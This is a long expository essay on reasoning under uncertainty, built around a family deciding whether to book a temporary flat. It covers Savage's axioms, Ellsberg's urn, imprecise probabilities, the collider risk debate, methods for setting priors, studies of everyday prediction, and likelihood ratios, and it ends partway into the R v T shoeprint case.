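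A Bayesian may reply that such a person thinks the two possibilities equally likely. We can test this by making one option slightly better. Suppose the family can't choose between a £100 bet on a late kitchen and a £100 bet on a coin landing heads. If it thought the two equally likely, it would choose the kitchen bet once that prize rose to £101. If it still can't choose, it didn't think them equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), the philosopher Mark Kaplan goes further and thinks precision is sometimes a mistake. He wrote that people who force themselves to rank every pair of options are "not giving evidence its due".

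### Savage's axioms

The American statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead of beliefs. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he gave seven axioms for a rational person's preferences among acts, where each act has an outcome in every possible state of the world. One axiom requires the preferences to be complete, so that for any two acts the person either prefers one or is indifferent. Another, usually called the *sure-thing principle*, requires the person to compare two acts by ignoring any states in which they have the same outcome.

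Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven axioms chooses as if they had an exact probability for every event and a value for every outcome, and picked the act with the highest average value. Other people could find those probabilities by offering bets. Suppose the family would rather bet on the kitchen being late than on drawing a red ball from an urn with 54 red balls out of 100, but would rather bet on the urn if 56 were red. Then its probability for the kitchen being late must be about 55%.

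Savage believed people would want to follow the axioms once they had thought about them. The economist Daniel Ellsberg looked for cases in which people would reject them even after reflection. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each bet wins if the marble is one of the colours shown for that bet.

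| Bet | Red (30) | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | wins | | |
| II | | wins | |
| III | wins | | wins |
| IV | | wins | wins |

Many people prefer I to II because they know that exactly 30 marbles win in I. They also prefer IV to III because they know that exactly 60 win in IV. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than blue. Preferring IV to III implies that blue or yellow is more probable than red or yellow, and therefore that blue is more probable than red. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which implies that adding the same win to both bets should not reverse a preference. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with a win on yellow added to each.

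Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people behave this way deliberately, following a simple rule, and do not wish to change. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* describes his challenge as inside criticism, from people who accepted in principle that probabilities could be personal. That shared premise made the challenge awkward for Savage.

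Two things limit how much the urn shows. Some later experiments found the pattern less common than people had thought. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein also suggested that people bring a sensible suspicion from everyday life, where anybody who offers a bet on an urn with unknown contents probably knows something about it. A person who suspects a trick can make Ellsberg's choices and still have exact probabilities. This suggestion explains the experimental results better than it answers Ellsberg, who could still ask what someone should choose if they were sure there was no trick.

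Savage himself thought that in practice people could apply his theory only to what he called "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what could happen. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would require a person to survey every possible state of the world and choose a single plan for the rest of their life. Savage thought this ridiculous, and believed that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess this way. He had no general rule for choosing small worlds and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

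The family's small world contains only two states: the kitchen is finished late, or it is finished on time. It leaves out the possibility that the builder goes bankrupt, the move is postponed, or the landlord of the flat cancels. This model is probably good enough here, but we can't confirm that from the axioms.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, object on different grounds. Someone with no information has to choose a prior arbitrarily. If the prior then affects what they do, they argue, it is more rational to admit to having no basis for one than to pretend. They see rationality as a compromise between being consistent and being able to justify one's beliefs. In *Rationality of Belief* (2004), they call consistency too weak a test because it doesn't separate sensible beliefs from silly ones, and too strong because people often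 lack the information to form a prior. They add that if a Bayesian's model already includes every source of uncertainty, Bayesian updating can't explain where the model's prior came from.

A defender of Savage can answer that the family has to do something. If it books the flat for £900, it acts as though the probability were at least 60%, so it might as well decide openly what it thinks the probability is. This is good practical advice when money depends on the answer, but it is weaker as an argument about belief. A family that decided by tossing a coin would also act as though the probability were above or below 60%, and we would learn nothing about its beliefs from the toss.

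### Using a range instead of a number

Requiring a single betting price, a single real number or a complete ranking of options rules out a range of probabilities from the start. Some philosophers and statisticians drop that requirement, keep most of the others, and represent a person's belief by an *imprecise probability*, which is a range or set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact credence, and the person believes what the members agree on.

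The family might include every probability from 40% to 67%. Bayes' rule updates each of them when evidence arrives. If the evidence were three times as probable for a late kitchen as for an on-time one, the 40% would become 67% and the 67% would become 86%.

An advantage of ranges is that they can show how much a person knows. Keynes noticed that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way gives us a more substantial basis for our conclusion. He called this the *weight* of evidence. The philosopher James Joyce illustrates it with two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. A person with exact credences might reasonably give heads 50% for both, while a person with imprecise credences can give 50% for the first and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second.

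Bayesians reply that their theory already distinguishes the coins, because one more head would hardly change the credence for the tested coin but might greatly change the credence for the untested one. This is true, but it doesn't justify the common preference for betting on the tested coin. The width of a probability range is also an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other provide a good deal of evidence but may still leave a wide range.

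The main difficulty with ranges is that they may not settle a decision. If the flat costs £300, booking is the better choice at every probability in the family's range. If it costs £900, booking is better only at probabilities above 60%, and the range includes values on both sides of 60%, so the family still doesn't know what to do even though it has described its uncertainty honestly.

The family could adopt a cautious rule, such as choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Without the flat, the expected loss runs from £600 to £1,000, depending on which member of the committee is right. The flat costs £900, which is less than the worst of these, so the family would book. But this in effect lets the 67% member decide, and the philosopher Adam Elga has argued that no rule for making decisions with ranges of probabilities is satisfactory.

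In a version of Elga's example, someone offers you two bets in succession on a coin that may be biased in either direction. Bet A loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails. Bet B wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. If your probability of heads ranges from 0% to 100%, the expected result of each bet ranges from a loss of £10 to a gain of £15, so a cautious person may turn each down. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. Elga concluded that refusing both would be irrational and that rational credences must be exact.

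Other philosophers pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both, and they note that the rule Elga's critics favoured gives odd advice in other problems. No decision rule is generally accepted.

Ranges can also prevent learning. If the family started with every probability from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence would narrow the range, because Bayes' rule leaves 0% and 100% unchanged and the updated values between them still cover everything in between. Vallinder discusses this problem in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* for people who want a range to contain every credence compatible with the evidence. To learn anything, the family has to exclude some probabilities at the start, and choosing the limits also takes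 judgement.

A range can even widen when someone learns something. The philosopher Roger White imagines a claim you know nothing about, so your credence in it ranges from 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether the claim is true takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend hides the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands showing the claim. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50%. Now you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your credence in heads must also range from 0% to 100%. The same would have happened if the coin had shown the denial. White took this as evidence against imprecise credences. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, reply that similar losses of opinion occur in a much wider class of theories, so the oddity can't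 count against imprecise credences alone.

### The collider and the made-up number

People who want a single number but have no data can make one up. Yudkowsky advises against this in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. "Numbers should come from numbers", he writes, and a person who turns a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" should not expect such events to happen once in a thousand times. He compares this to catching a ball, where a fielder who tried to calculate a probability for each landing spot would do worse than one who relied on instinct. He does see some value in turning feelings into numbers, because it can expose inconsistencies. The family might notice, for example, that it had given a higher probability to a late finish caused by a supplier than to a late finish from any cause.

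His main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and physicists published arguments that it could not. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, a speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that these arguments contained a mistake and, if they did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives at least a 1 in a million chance of destruction, or at least 6,500 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive.

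A related paper by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), *Probing the Improbable*, explains the reasoning. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that someone should actually act on is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so a smaller figure in the report would barely change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists published no odds of a black-hole disaster at the collider, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke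 of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at the Oxford conference. Nobody can be that sure that a long scientific argument contains no mistake.

Ord and colleagues give some evidence about how often mistakes occur. One statistical model suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them checked papers as closely as the leading journals do, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1–2% of administrations. An important argument for the safety of an earlier American collider had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall, far larger than the argument's own estimate of the risk of disaster, which was less than 2 in a billion per year. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety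 case. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

The first 1 in 1,000 therefore has some basis in counts, although papers in biomedicine are a loose reference class for papers in physics. The second has no such basis, and Ord and colleagues accept that we have "very little idea" how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument failed. Yet the second number affects the result just as much. If it were one in a billion, the total in the example would fall from just over one in a million to one in a billion, the same as the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues used different figures to illustrate the collider case. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a serious flaw were 1 in 10,000, the probability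 of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

Yudkowsky accepted the warning that the analysis might be wrong but objected to putting numbers on it, for three reasons. The numbers make shaky reasoning look more authoritative than it is. They direct attention to a single case, when the better question is whether to ban every physics experiment that nobody can prove safe. They also make it seem that another paper could change the decision, although no paper could remove the doubt that "the analysis may be wrong".

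Ord and colleagues have a good answer to the last objection. No paper can remove the doubt, but a separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce it. The physicists' analysis of black holes had three layers. They first argued that black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would also be unable to shed their electric charge, and charged ones created naturally by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. The real figure is probably higher because the layers may share mistaken assumptions, but the extra arguments still help.

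Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a machine with a known one in a million chance of destroying the world than he is by the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He prefers to stay inconsistent until he sees a change that would make him more accurate. Collisions began in 2009 and did no harm, but this can't settle the dispute, because that outcome was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

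### The case for stating numbers anyway

Scott Alexander takes the opposite side in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who conclude, without any formal model, that people are unlikely to land on Mars before 2050. Everyone accepts that they may say so. But "unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might act differently in the two cases. He argues that replacing a few vague words with a hundred-step scale just makes the experts easier to understand.

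Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, in reply to the complaint that numbers imply more knowledge than the speaker has. He gives 50% to a fair coin, to a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to an unidentified process whose results someone has arbitrarily divided into "heads" and "tails". The word "no" works the same way. It is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied thoroughly, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

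Alexander's strongest argument concerns Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record. The team might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Over many such questions, an oil trader who relied on the team's numbers would do better than one who chose numbers at random or always added five points to the team's. If the 17% behaves in every way like a probability, Alexander sees no reason to call it anything else.

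This is a good reason to use numbers from people who have a record of accurate forecasts on the same kind of question. It is a weaker reason to use numbers from someone who has never checked their forecasts, as Alexander partly concedes when he says that most people's numbers would be worse than Samotsvety's. The reply about the three coins is also incomplete. Someone who hears "50%" may need to know how much evidence is behind it, for example to decide whether to wait and find out more, and being able to ask helps only if they do.

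Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than they seem to. Both think informal reasoning comes first, and Alexander acknowledges that a person may mean nothing more by "1%" than "seems unlikely". They differ over what happens when someone turns such a feeling into a number. Alexander thinks the listener gains precision, whereas Yudkowsky thinks both speaker and listener are likely to trust the number too much. For questions that resolve within a few years, this is partly a factual matter that forecasting tests can help settle. Such tests can't help with the collider, because nobody can build up a record of predicting how often the world ends when a safety argument fails.

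How people use the number also matters. A trader who treats 17% as 20% loses a little money, but someone who multiplies two guesses and the Earth's population together can turn a tiny error in a guess into thousands of expected deaths. Stating a made-up number as a summary of one's opinion is much safer than using it in a calculation whose answer depends almost entirely on it.

The family's problem at £900 is closer to the trader's. Yudkowsky concedes that any numerical basis is usually better than a vague feeling, and the family has two counts of late jobs to work from, 160 out of 400 and four out of six. It still needs a way to combine them into a single starting probability.

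## Setting a prior without frequencies

The family wants one starting probability that the kitchen will be late, and it has two counts to base it on. Many people have no counts, and the family would have none either if nobody had run a trade survey and the builder had just set up in business.

### Equal shares among the possibilities

The oldest way to get a prior is to give every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour one. This rule, which Keynes called the *principle of indifference*, suits games of chance.

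Elsewhere the answer depends on how a person lists the possibilities. If the family gives equal probabilities to "late" and "on time", it gets 50% for a late finish. If it gives equal probabilities to "on time", "up to a week late" and "more than a week late", it gets 67%, although it has learned nothing new about the builder.

The same problem arises when the unknown is a quantity, and there it can't be explained by saying that the longer list splits a single possibility in two. Suppose the family is sure the job will take between 4 and 12 weeks, and the 1 June deadline is six weeks after the start. If it spreads its credence evenly over the durations, the probability of a late finish is 75%, because six of the eight weeks in the range fall after the deadline. But it could just as well spread its credence evenly over the builder's speed, which must lie between 1/12 and 1/4 of a kitchen per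 week. He will be late if he does less than 1/6 of a kitchen per week, which is halfway along that range, so the probability is 50%. With the flat at £900 and the threshold at 60%, the family would book if it used durations but not if it used speeds.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known puzzle of this kind in 1889. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer depends on what you treat as equally likely. It is 1/3 if you join two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if you pick a random distance from the centre and draw the chord there, and 1/4 if you pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint.

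Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question has one answer if we take it to be about straws thrown from a distance. The question doesn't specify the circle's exact size or position, so the answer shouldn't change if someone moves the circle slightly or shrinks it, and only 1/2 meets that condition. He and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a circle on the floor, and their results agreed with his solution. The argument is good for straws, but it depends on knowing which changes to the problem make no difference, and the family doesn't know that about weeks and speeds.

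### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also extended the principle of indifference to people who know a little. He borrowed a measure of uncertainty called *entropy* from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For possibilities with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

H = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one possibility is certain and greatest when all are equally probable. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set of probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. He argued that any other choice would assume information you don't have.

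His standard example is a die whose throws average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities have that average. The one with the highest entropy assigns 5.4%, 7.9%, 11.4%, 16.5%, 24.0% and 34.7% to faces one through six, so each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it. If you know nothing about the average, the rule gives 1/6 to each face, as the principle of indifference does.

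Suppose the family knows only that kitchen jobs like theirs take eight weeks on average. The highest-entropy distribution for a positive quantity with a known average is the exponential, which gives a 47% probability that the job will take more than six weeks. It also makes the first day the most probable finishing day. That is implausible, so the family must know something more, perhaps that jobs typically fall within about two weeks of the average. If it adds a standard deviation of two weeks, the highest-entropy distribution becomes a bell curve, and the probability of taking more than six weeks rises to 84%.

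This is useful because an absurd result prompts people to say what else they know. But the answer is only as good as the list of facts, and it can change a lot when someone remembers another fact. People who know an exact average usually also have the data behind it and can use that. For continuous quantities, Jaynes also needed a baseline distribution to represent complete ignorance, so the family would still have to choose between weeks and speeds.

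### Lotteries and experts

Equal shares and maximum entropy are attempts to set a prior without relying on anyone's opinion. The alternative is to measure an opinion carefully, for example using Savage's comparison with a lottery. Someone adjusts the number of red balls in an urn until a member of the family has no preference between betting on drawing a red ball and betting that the kitchen will be late.

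People find such choices easier than naming a probability, and the size of the prize doesn't matter because it is the same on both sides. The method has two weaknesses. Someone who dislikes unknown odds, like the people who made Ellsberg's choices, will lean towards the urn whichever outcome she is asked about. She might be unable to choose at 45 red balls when betting on a late kitchen and also at 45 when betting on a punctual one, so her two credences would add up to only 90%. Asking both ways exposes this. The second weakness is that a prize for a late kitchen would partly make up for the family's £1,500, so they may find that bet more attractive than its probability warrants. It would be better to ask a friend with no stake in the outcome.

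*Structured elicitation* is a way of questioning several people with relevant knowledge that limits the usual errors. An organiser first defines the question so that everyone answers the same one, specifying, for example, whether a kitchen with a missing tap counts as late. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest values they think plausible, and only afterwards a best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. The experts compare answers, explain their differences and revise, and the organiser combines the revised answers, often by averaging. Roger Cooke, an American risk analyst, developed a version in which the experts also answer questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know, and the organiser gives more weight to those who do well.

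Such methods can bring out knowledge that nobody has tabulated, such as a supplier's impression that this builder orders his worktops late. They take time, though, and averaging won't remove a mistake that all the experts share. Defining the question also takes more effort than it seems. French (2025), in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, draws on fifty years of statistical and decision analysis and complains that statisticians seldom discuss this stage in depth, although sound inference depends on it.

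### A broad class and a few close cases

Suppose the family again has its survey, in which 160 of 400 kitchens were late, as well as the builder's own record of four late jobs in six. The standard tool for combining them is the *beta distribution*.

Write θ for the builder's long-run rate of late jobs, the share that would run late if he did a very large number. The family doesn't know θ, so it spreads its credence over every value from 0 to 1. A beta distribution does this with a curve whose height at each value is proportional to

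θ^(*a*−1) × (1 − θ)^(*b*−1)

The numbers *a* and *b* set the shape of the curve. Its average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is the probability that the next job will be late.

The curve is convenient because it is easy to update. If the rate is θ, the probability of *k* late jobs and *m* punctual ones, in a given order, is θ^*k* × (1 − θ)^*m*. Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by this probability, adding *k* to one exponent and *m* to the other. The result is another beta distribution, with *a* + *k* in place of *a* and *b* + *m* in place of *b*. In effect, *a* and *b* are the numbers of imaginary late and punctual jobs that the family adds to the real ones.

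Suppose the family counts the survey as ten jobs, four late and six punctual. After adding the builder's six real jobs, the family has eight late jobs out of sixteen, a probability of 50%. Someone who ignores the survey might start with a flat curve, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. That curve has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, which gives five late jobs out of eight, or 62.5%. The two results fall on opposite sides of the 60% threshold. At 50%, the family is £150 better off on average not booking the £900 flat, and at 62.5% it is £37.50 better off booking.

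| Prior | Imaginary jobs (late, punctual) | After 4 late jobs in 6 | After 400 late jobs in 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey counted as ten jobs | 4, 6 | 50% | 66.2% |
| Flat | 1, 1 | 62.5% | 66.6% |

The last column shows the answers if the builder had done 600 kitchens and finished 400 late. The priors are as far apart as before, but the answers now differ by less than half a percentage point and lead to the same decision. With this much data, people who started with different priors can stop arguing about them. Porta Mana, Månsson and Björk (2007) add in *The Laplace-Jaynes approach to induction* that the priors must be compatible, meaning that neither person rules out rates the other thinks possible. Someone certain from the start that the builder finishes at most half of all jobs late will not reach 66%, however many jobs they count.

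With six jobs, the family does have to choose. The flat prior again gives equal shares, this time over rates, and it has the same defect, because an even spread over rates isn't an even spread over odds. It also ignores the survey's 400 relevant kitchens. The survey is the better starting point, but it counts as ten jobs rather than 400 because it is much weaker evidence about this builder, who may differ from the average, than about kitchens in general. The right weight depends on how much builders vary. Counting the survey as ten jobs means assuming that most builders' late rates are within about 15 points of 40%. If builders hardly differed, the survey should count for far more. Counting it as 50 jobs would make the family's probability 43%, and counting it as 400 would make it 40.4%. If the survey recorded who did each job, the family could measure the variation instead of guessing it.

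The choice of ten doesn't matter much here. The probability reaches 60% only if we give the survey the weight of two jobs or fewer. Anyone who gives a survey of 400 kitchens more weight than that should turn down the flat at £900.

The method also accounts for how much new evidence should change a probability, as with the tested and untested coins. If the family's 50% came from a flat curve alone, one late job would raise it to 67%. Because it also reflects sixteen past jobs, eight of them late, another late job would raise it only to 53%.

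The beta calculation ignores the order of the jobs. It gives 50% whether the four late kitchens were the builder's first four or his last four, though most people would find the last four more worrying. Bruno de Finetti called the judgement that order doesn't matter *exchangeability*. Porta Mana and colleagues point out that probability theory can't settle which events are similar enough to be treated this way. The family has to decide that from what it knows about the builder.

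### Priors learned from experience

People may learn from experience how everyday quantities such as queue times are distributed, without formally fitting a curve, in which case their hunches would make reasonable priors. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested this with two groups of American undergraduates, 208 in one and 142 in the other. Each student read short questions that gave one figure and asked for a total, such as how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will take altogether, or how long a man who is now 39 will live. Each topic had five different starting figures, and each student saw only one figure per topic.

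The researchers compared the answers with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution, which they took from sources such as film databases and mortality tables. The ideal reasoner assumes the question was equally likely to come at any point along the total, multiplies the resulting likelihood by the prior, and reports the median of the result, which the true total is equally likely to be above or below. The shape of the prior determines the form of the best guess.

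| Quantity | Shape of the real distribution | Best guess of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | The average, then slightly more than the figure so far once that nears the average |
| Film takings, poem lengths | Many small values, a few enormous ones | The figure so far times a constant |
| Pharaohs' reigns, terms in the US House of Representatives | A hump with a long tail | The figure so far plus a constant |

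Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the prior for a film's total *T* is proportional to *T*^−γ for some positive γ. The probability of catching a film at one particular point in its takings is proportional to 1/*T*. After a film has taken *t*, the probability that its total will exceed some larger figure *x* is therefore (*t*/*x*)^γ. Setting this to one half gives the median prediction, *x* = 2^(1/γ) × *t*. For real films the multiple 2^(1/γ) is about 1.5, so a film that has taken $40 million should finish at around $60 million. The same rule fails for life spans, because it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man at 112.

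The students' median answers followed the ideal curves closely for life spans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in the House, and also for cake baking times, whose distribution has no simple shape. For pharaohs' reigns the answers had the right form but were too high. The true distribution implies adding about six and a half years to the reign so far. Another 35 students, asked how long a typical pharaoh ruled, gave a median answer of 30 years. That implies adding about twelve and a half years, which matched the earlier guesses. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students reasoned by analogy with modern monarchs and didn't allow enough for shorter lives in ancient Egypt.

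Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei objected in 2008 that individual students might not be accurate, because each had answered each question only once and the study showed only that the group's median was good. They proposed that a person remembers two examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smallest one that exceeds the figure in the question. If neither does, the person guesses somewhat above that figure. Each person's answers would be crude, but the median over many people with different relatives would reflect the real distribution. A simulation of this rule fitted the students' data even better than the Bayesian model did.

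Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked 35 people in Australia and the United States 20 questions on each of eight topics, using each answer to make the next question. If someone predicted that a man would die at 80, the next man's age was a random number up to 80. Under the two-memories rule, a person's answers soon stop changing, because once the age in the question falls below the smaller remembered value, the person gives that value every time. If people instead draw each answer at random from a Bayesian's updated distribution, their answers keep varying and eventually have the same distribution as their prior, so researchers can also use the procedure to estimate the prior.

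Over the last ten questions on each topic, people on average still gave higher totals when the starting figure was higher. For film takings, all but one of the 35 did. The spread of the answers resembled the real distributions. The Bayesian model's average error was about a third of that of the two-memories rule, but the rule did slightly better for life spans and poems. One of the researchers had also devised the Bayesian model.

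Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that people might have a large stock of remembered cases and recall a few fresh ones each time, which would produce the same results. This hardly matters to someone who needs a prior, since a large stock of remembered cases is a reference class. It matters more that, on their account, each answer is a random draw and not the person's best estimate. One person's guess can then be far off even if their knowledge is good, so Mozer and colleagues had a point about relying on individuals. Asking several people and taking the median is safer.

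Marcus and Davis (2013) criticize the comparison itself. Anyone who hears the fifth line of a poem knows that the poem has at least five lines, so plotting total lengths makes mediocre guesses look accurate. When they plotted the lines still to come, the fit was visibly worse. They also doubt the assumption that a question is equally likely to come at any point. People's favourite lines are usually the first or last of a poem. Films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*, for example, took $158 million of its eventual $533 million in three days. A film that has been running for a while has therefore probably earned most of its total already, and students who predicted a total 50% higher than the earnings so far were guessing too high.

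Marcus and Davis concluded that a close fit proves little unless someone measures people's priors separately. Griffiths and Tenenbaum joined Goodman, Frank and colleagues in a reply, *Relevant and Robust* (2015). In *Still searching for principles*, Marcus and Davis accepted one of its corrections but not its general defence. They argued that without a theory of which model to use, researchers risk choosing whichever one fits after the fact. This criticism considerably weakens the claim that people's judgments are "optimal". It does less damage to the more modest finding that people treat life spans, film takings and reigns differently, roughly as their real distributions require.

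Experience helps people estimate some quantities more than others. In the Psychonomic Society's *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus*, Stephan Lewandowsky describes a study by Rachel Stephens and colleagues. Australians predicted cake baking times well but overestimated the length of bus routes in Beijing. Chinese participants did better on the buses than on the cakes, but they underestimated the routes. Australians also underestimated public transport routes in their own city. Both groups estimated the length of pharaohs' reigns well, unlike American students in a 2006 study. Stephens and colleagues think that people do best with quantities they have met as numbers, such as minutes in an oven, and that few passengers count the stops. By that reasoning, a neighbour who has had three kitchens fitted might have a good idea of what they cost but a poor idea of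 how many days late they were, unless she kept a record.

Prediction becomes more complicated when someone follows a single event as it unfolds. Suppose a train passenger says after 41 minutes that the whole journey will take 50, and says the same after 47 and 49 minutes. Under the Bayesian model, her prediction should rise gradually during the journey if her prior stays fixed. The model can produce her constant answers only if the middle of her prior falls from 50 minutes to 44 and then to 32, although she has learned nothing new about the route. Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, looked for these patterns in 401 forecasts by 39 people of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia.

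As the predicted peak drew near, several of the most active forecasters pushed it back, but by less than a fixed prior required. The forecasters also predicted an earlier peak when cases were rising fastest and a later one when growth slowed, perhaps because they understood that a fast-spreading infection soon runs out of people to infect. The model cannot use this information because its only evidence is the time already elapsed. Orr calls the findings provisional, and the study had no control group, but the results suggest that people with relevant knowledge use more than a remembered distribution of durations.

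### Writing the prior down

An explicit prior is useful mainly because other people can examine it. A sceptical brother-in-law can find little to dispute in "he'll probably be late", but if the family says it counted the survey as ten jobs, he can object that builders vary more than that. The family can then try five, which gives 55% and the same decision. French similarly argues that every statistical analysis in science involves subjective choices, such as which model to use and when the evidence is strong enough, and that Bayesian methods simply make some of those choices more visible.

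Visible numbers can also mislead. The figure of 62.5% looks like a measurement, but it comes from six kitchens and an assumption. Yudkowsky's warning about made-up numbers applies here, and "five late in eight, counting two imaginary jobs" would be a more honest report than the decimal. French, a Bayesian since 1971, also worries about people who believe in their models almost without question. Many Bayesians hold that every uncertainty should have a probability. French would dearly like that to be true but thinks there are exceptions, including uncertainty about how well a model matches the world. The beta calculation leaves out the chance that the builder's past jobs are a poor guide to this one.

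A number can also distort later judgements, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. If an irrelevant number can do this, a prior that the family has worked out carefully will surely affect its later judgements too. The family should therefore settle its prior before the builder offers his estimate, and ask each adult to write one down before anyone speaks.

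The family must also avoid using the same facts twice. The four late jobs are already included in the 50%, so they can't count again as evidence that the builder will be late this time. New evidence has to come from elsewhere, but it wouldn't need to be strong to matter. A probability of 50% means even odds, and the 60% threshold means odds of 3 to 2. At £900, the family should therefore book as soon as it learns something that is more than 1.5 times as probable if the builder will be late as it is if he will finish on time.

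## Judging the strength of evidence without a database

Shortly before the family has to decide about the £900 flat, the builder stops answering messages. Nobody keeps statistics on how often builders do this, so the family has to estimate the likelihood ratio itself, by judging how likely his silence would be if he were going to finish late compared with if he were going to finish on time.

Imagining specific cases makes these questions easier to answer. The family imagines ten builders in his position who will finish late, and guesses that six would have gone quiet by now because they are working elsewhere or avoiding an awkward conversation. Of ten who will finish on time, it guesses that two would have gone quiet, perhaps because they are on holiday or have lost a phone. Silence is then three times as likely from a late builder as from a punctual one, so the 50% prior moves from even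 odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who ignored the trade survey and started from 62.5%, or odds of 5 to 3, would end up at 5 to 1, or 83%.

Both figures are above the 60% threshold, so the family should book. The ratio of three is only a guess, but any ratio above 1.5 would raise even the lower prior past the threshold. If the family had guessed five and three instead of six and two, the ratio would be about 1.7 and they would still book. With five and four, the ratio would be 1.25, the lower prior would rise only to 56%, and the decision would again depend on the choice of prior.

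A builder's silence is evidence that he is running late only if late builders go quiet more often than punctual ones. People often consider only how often late builders go quiet. If this builder never answers messages on any job, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his silence isn't evidence either way.

The same guesses determine what the family should think if he does reply. Four of the ten late builders and eight of the ten punctual ones would have kept answering, so a reply has a ratio of one half. It would lower the 50% to 33% and the 62.5% to 45%, and the family should then turn down the flat. It would be inconsistent to treat silence as strong evidence but a reply as meaningless.

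### The shoeprint in R v T

Forensic scientists often have to judge ratios in this way, and an English murder case made the practice controversial. A jury convicted a man known only as T, partly because of shoe marks at the scene. Mr Ryder, an expert from the Forensic Science Service, compared the marks with Nike trainers that police had found in T's house. He testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific evidence" that the trainers had made the marks.

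Ryder based the word "moderate" on a calculation that he did not mention in court. *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (Kaye, 2012) describes the calculation. Ryder assumed that T's trainers would certainly correspond to the marks if they had made them, and then estimated how often someone else's shoes would correspond equally well.

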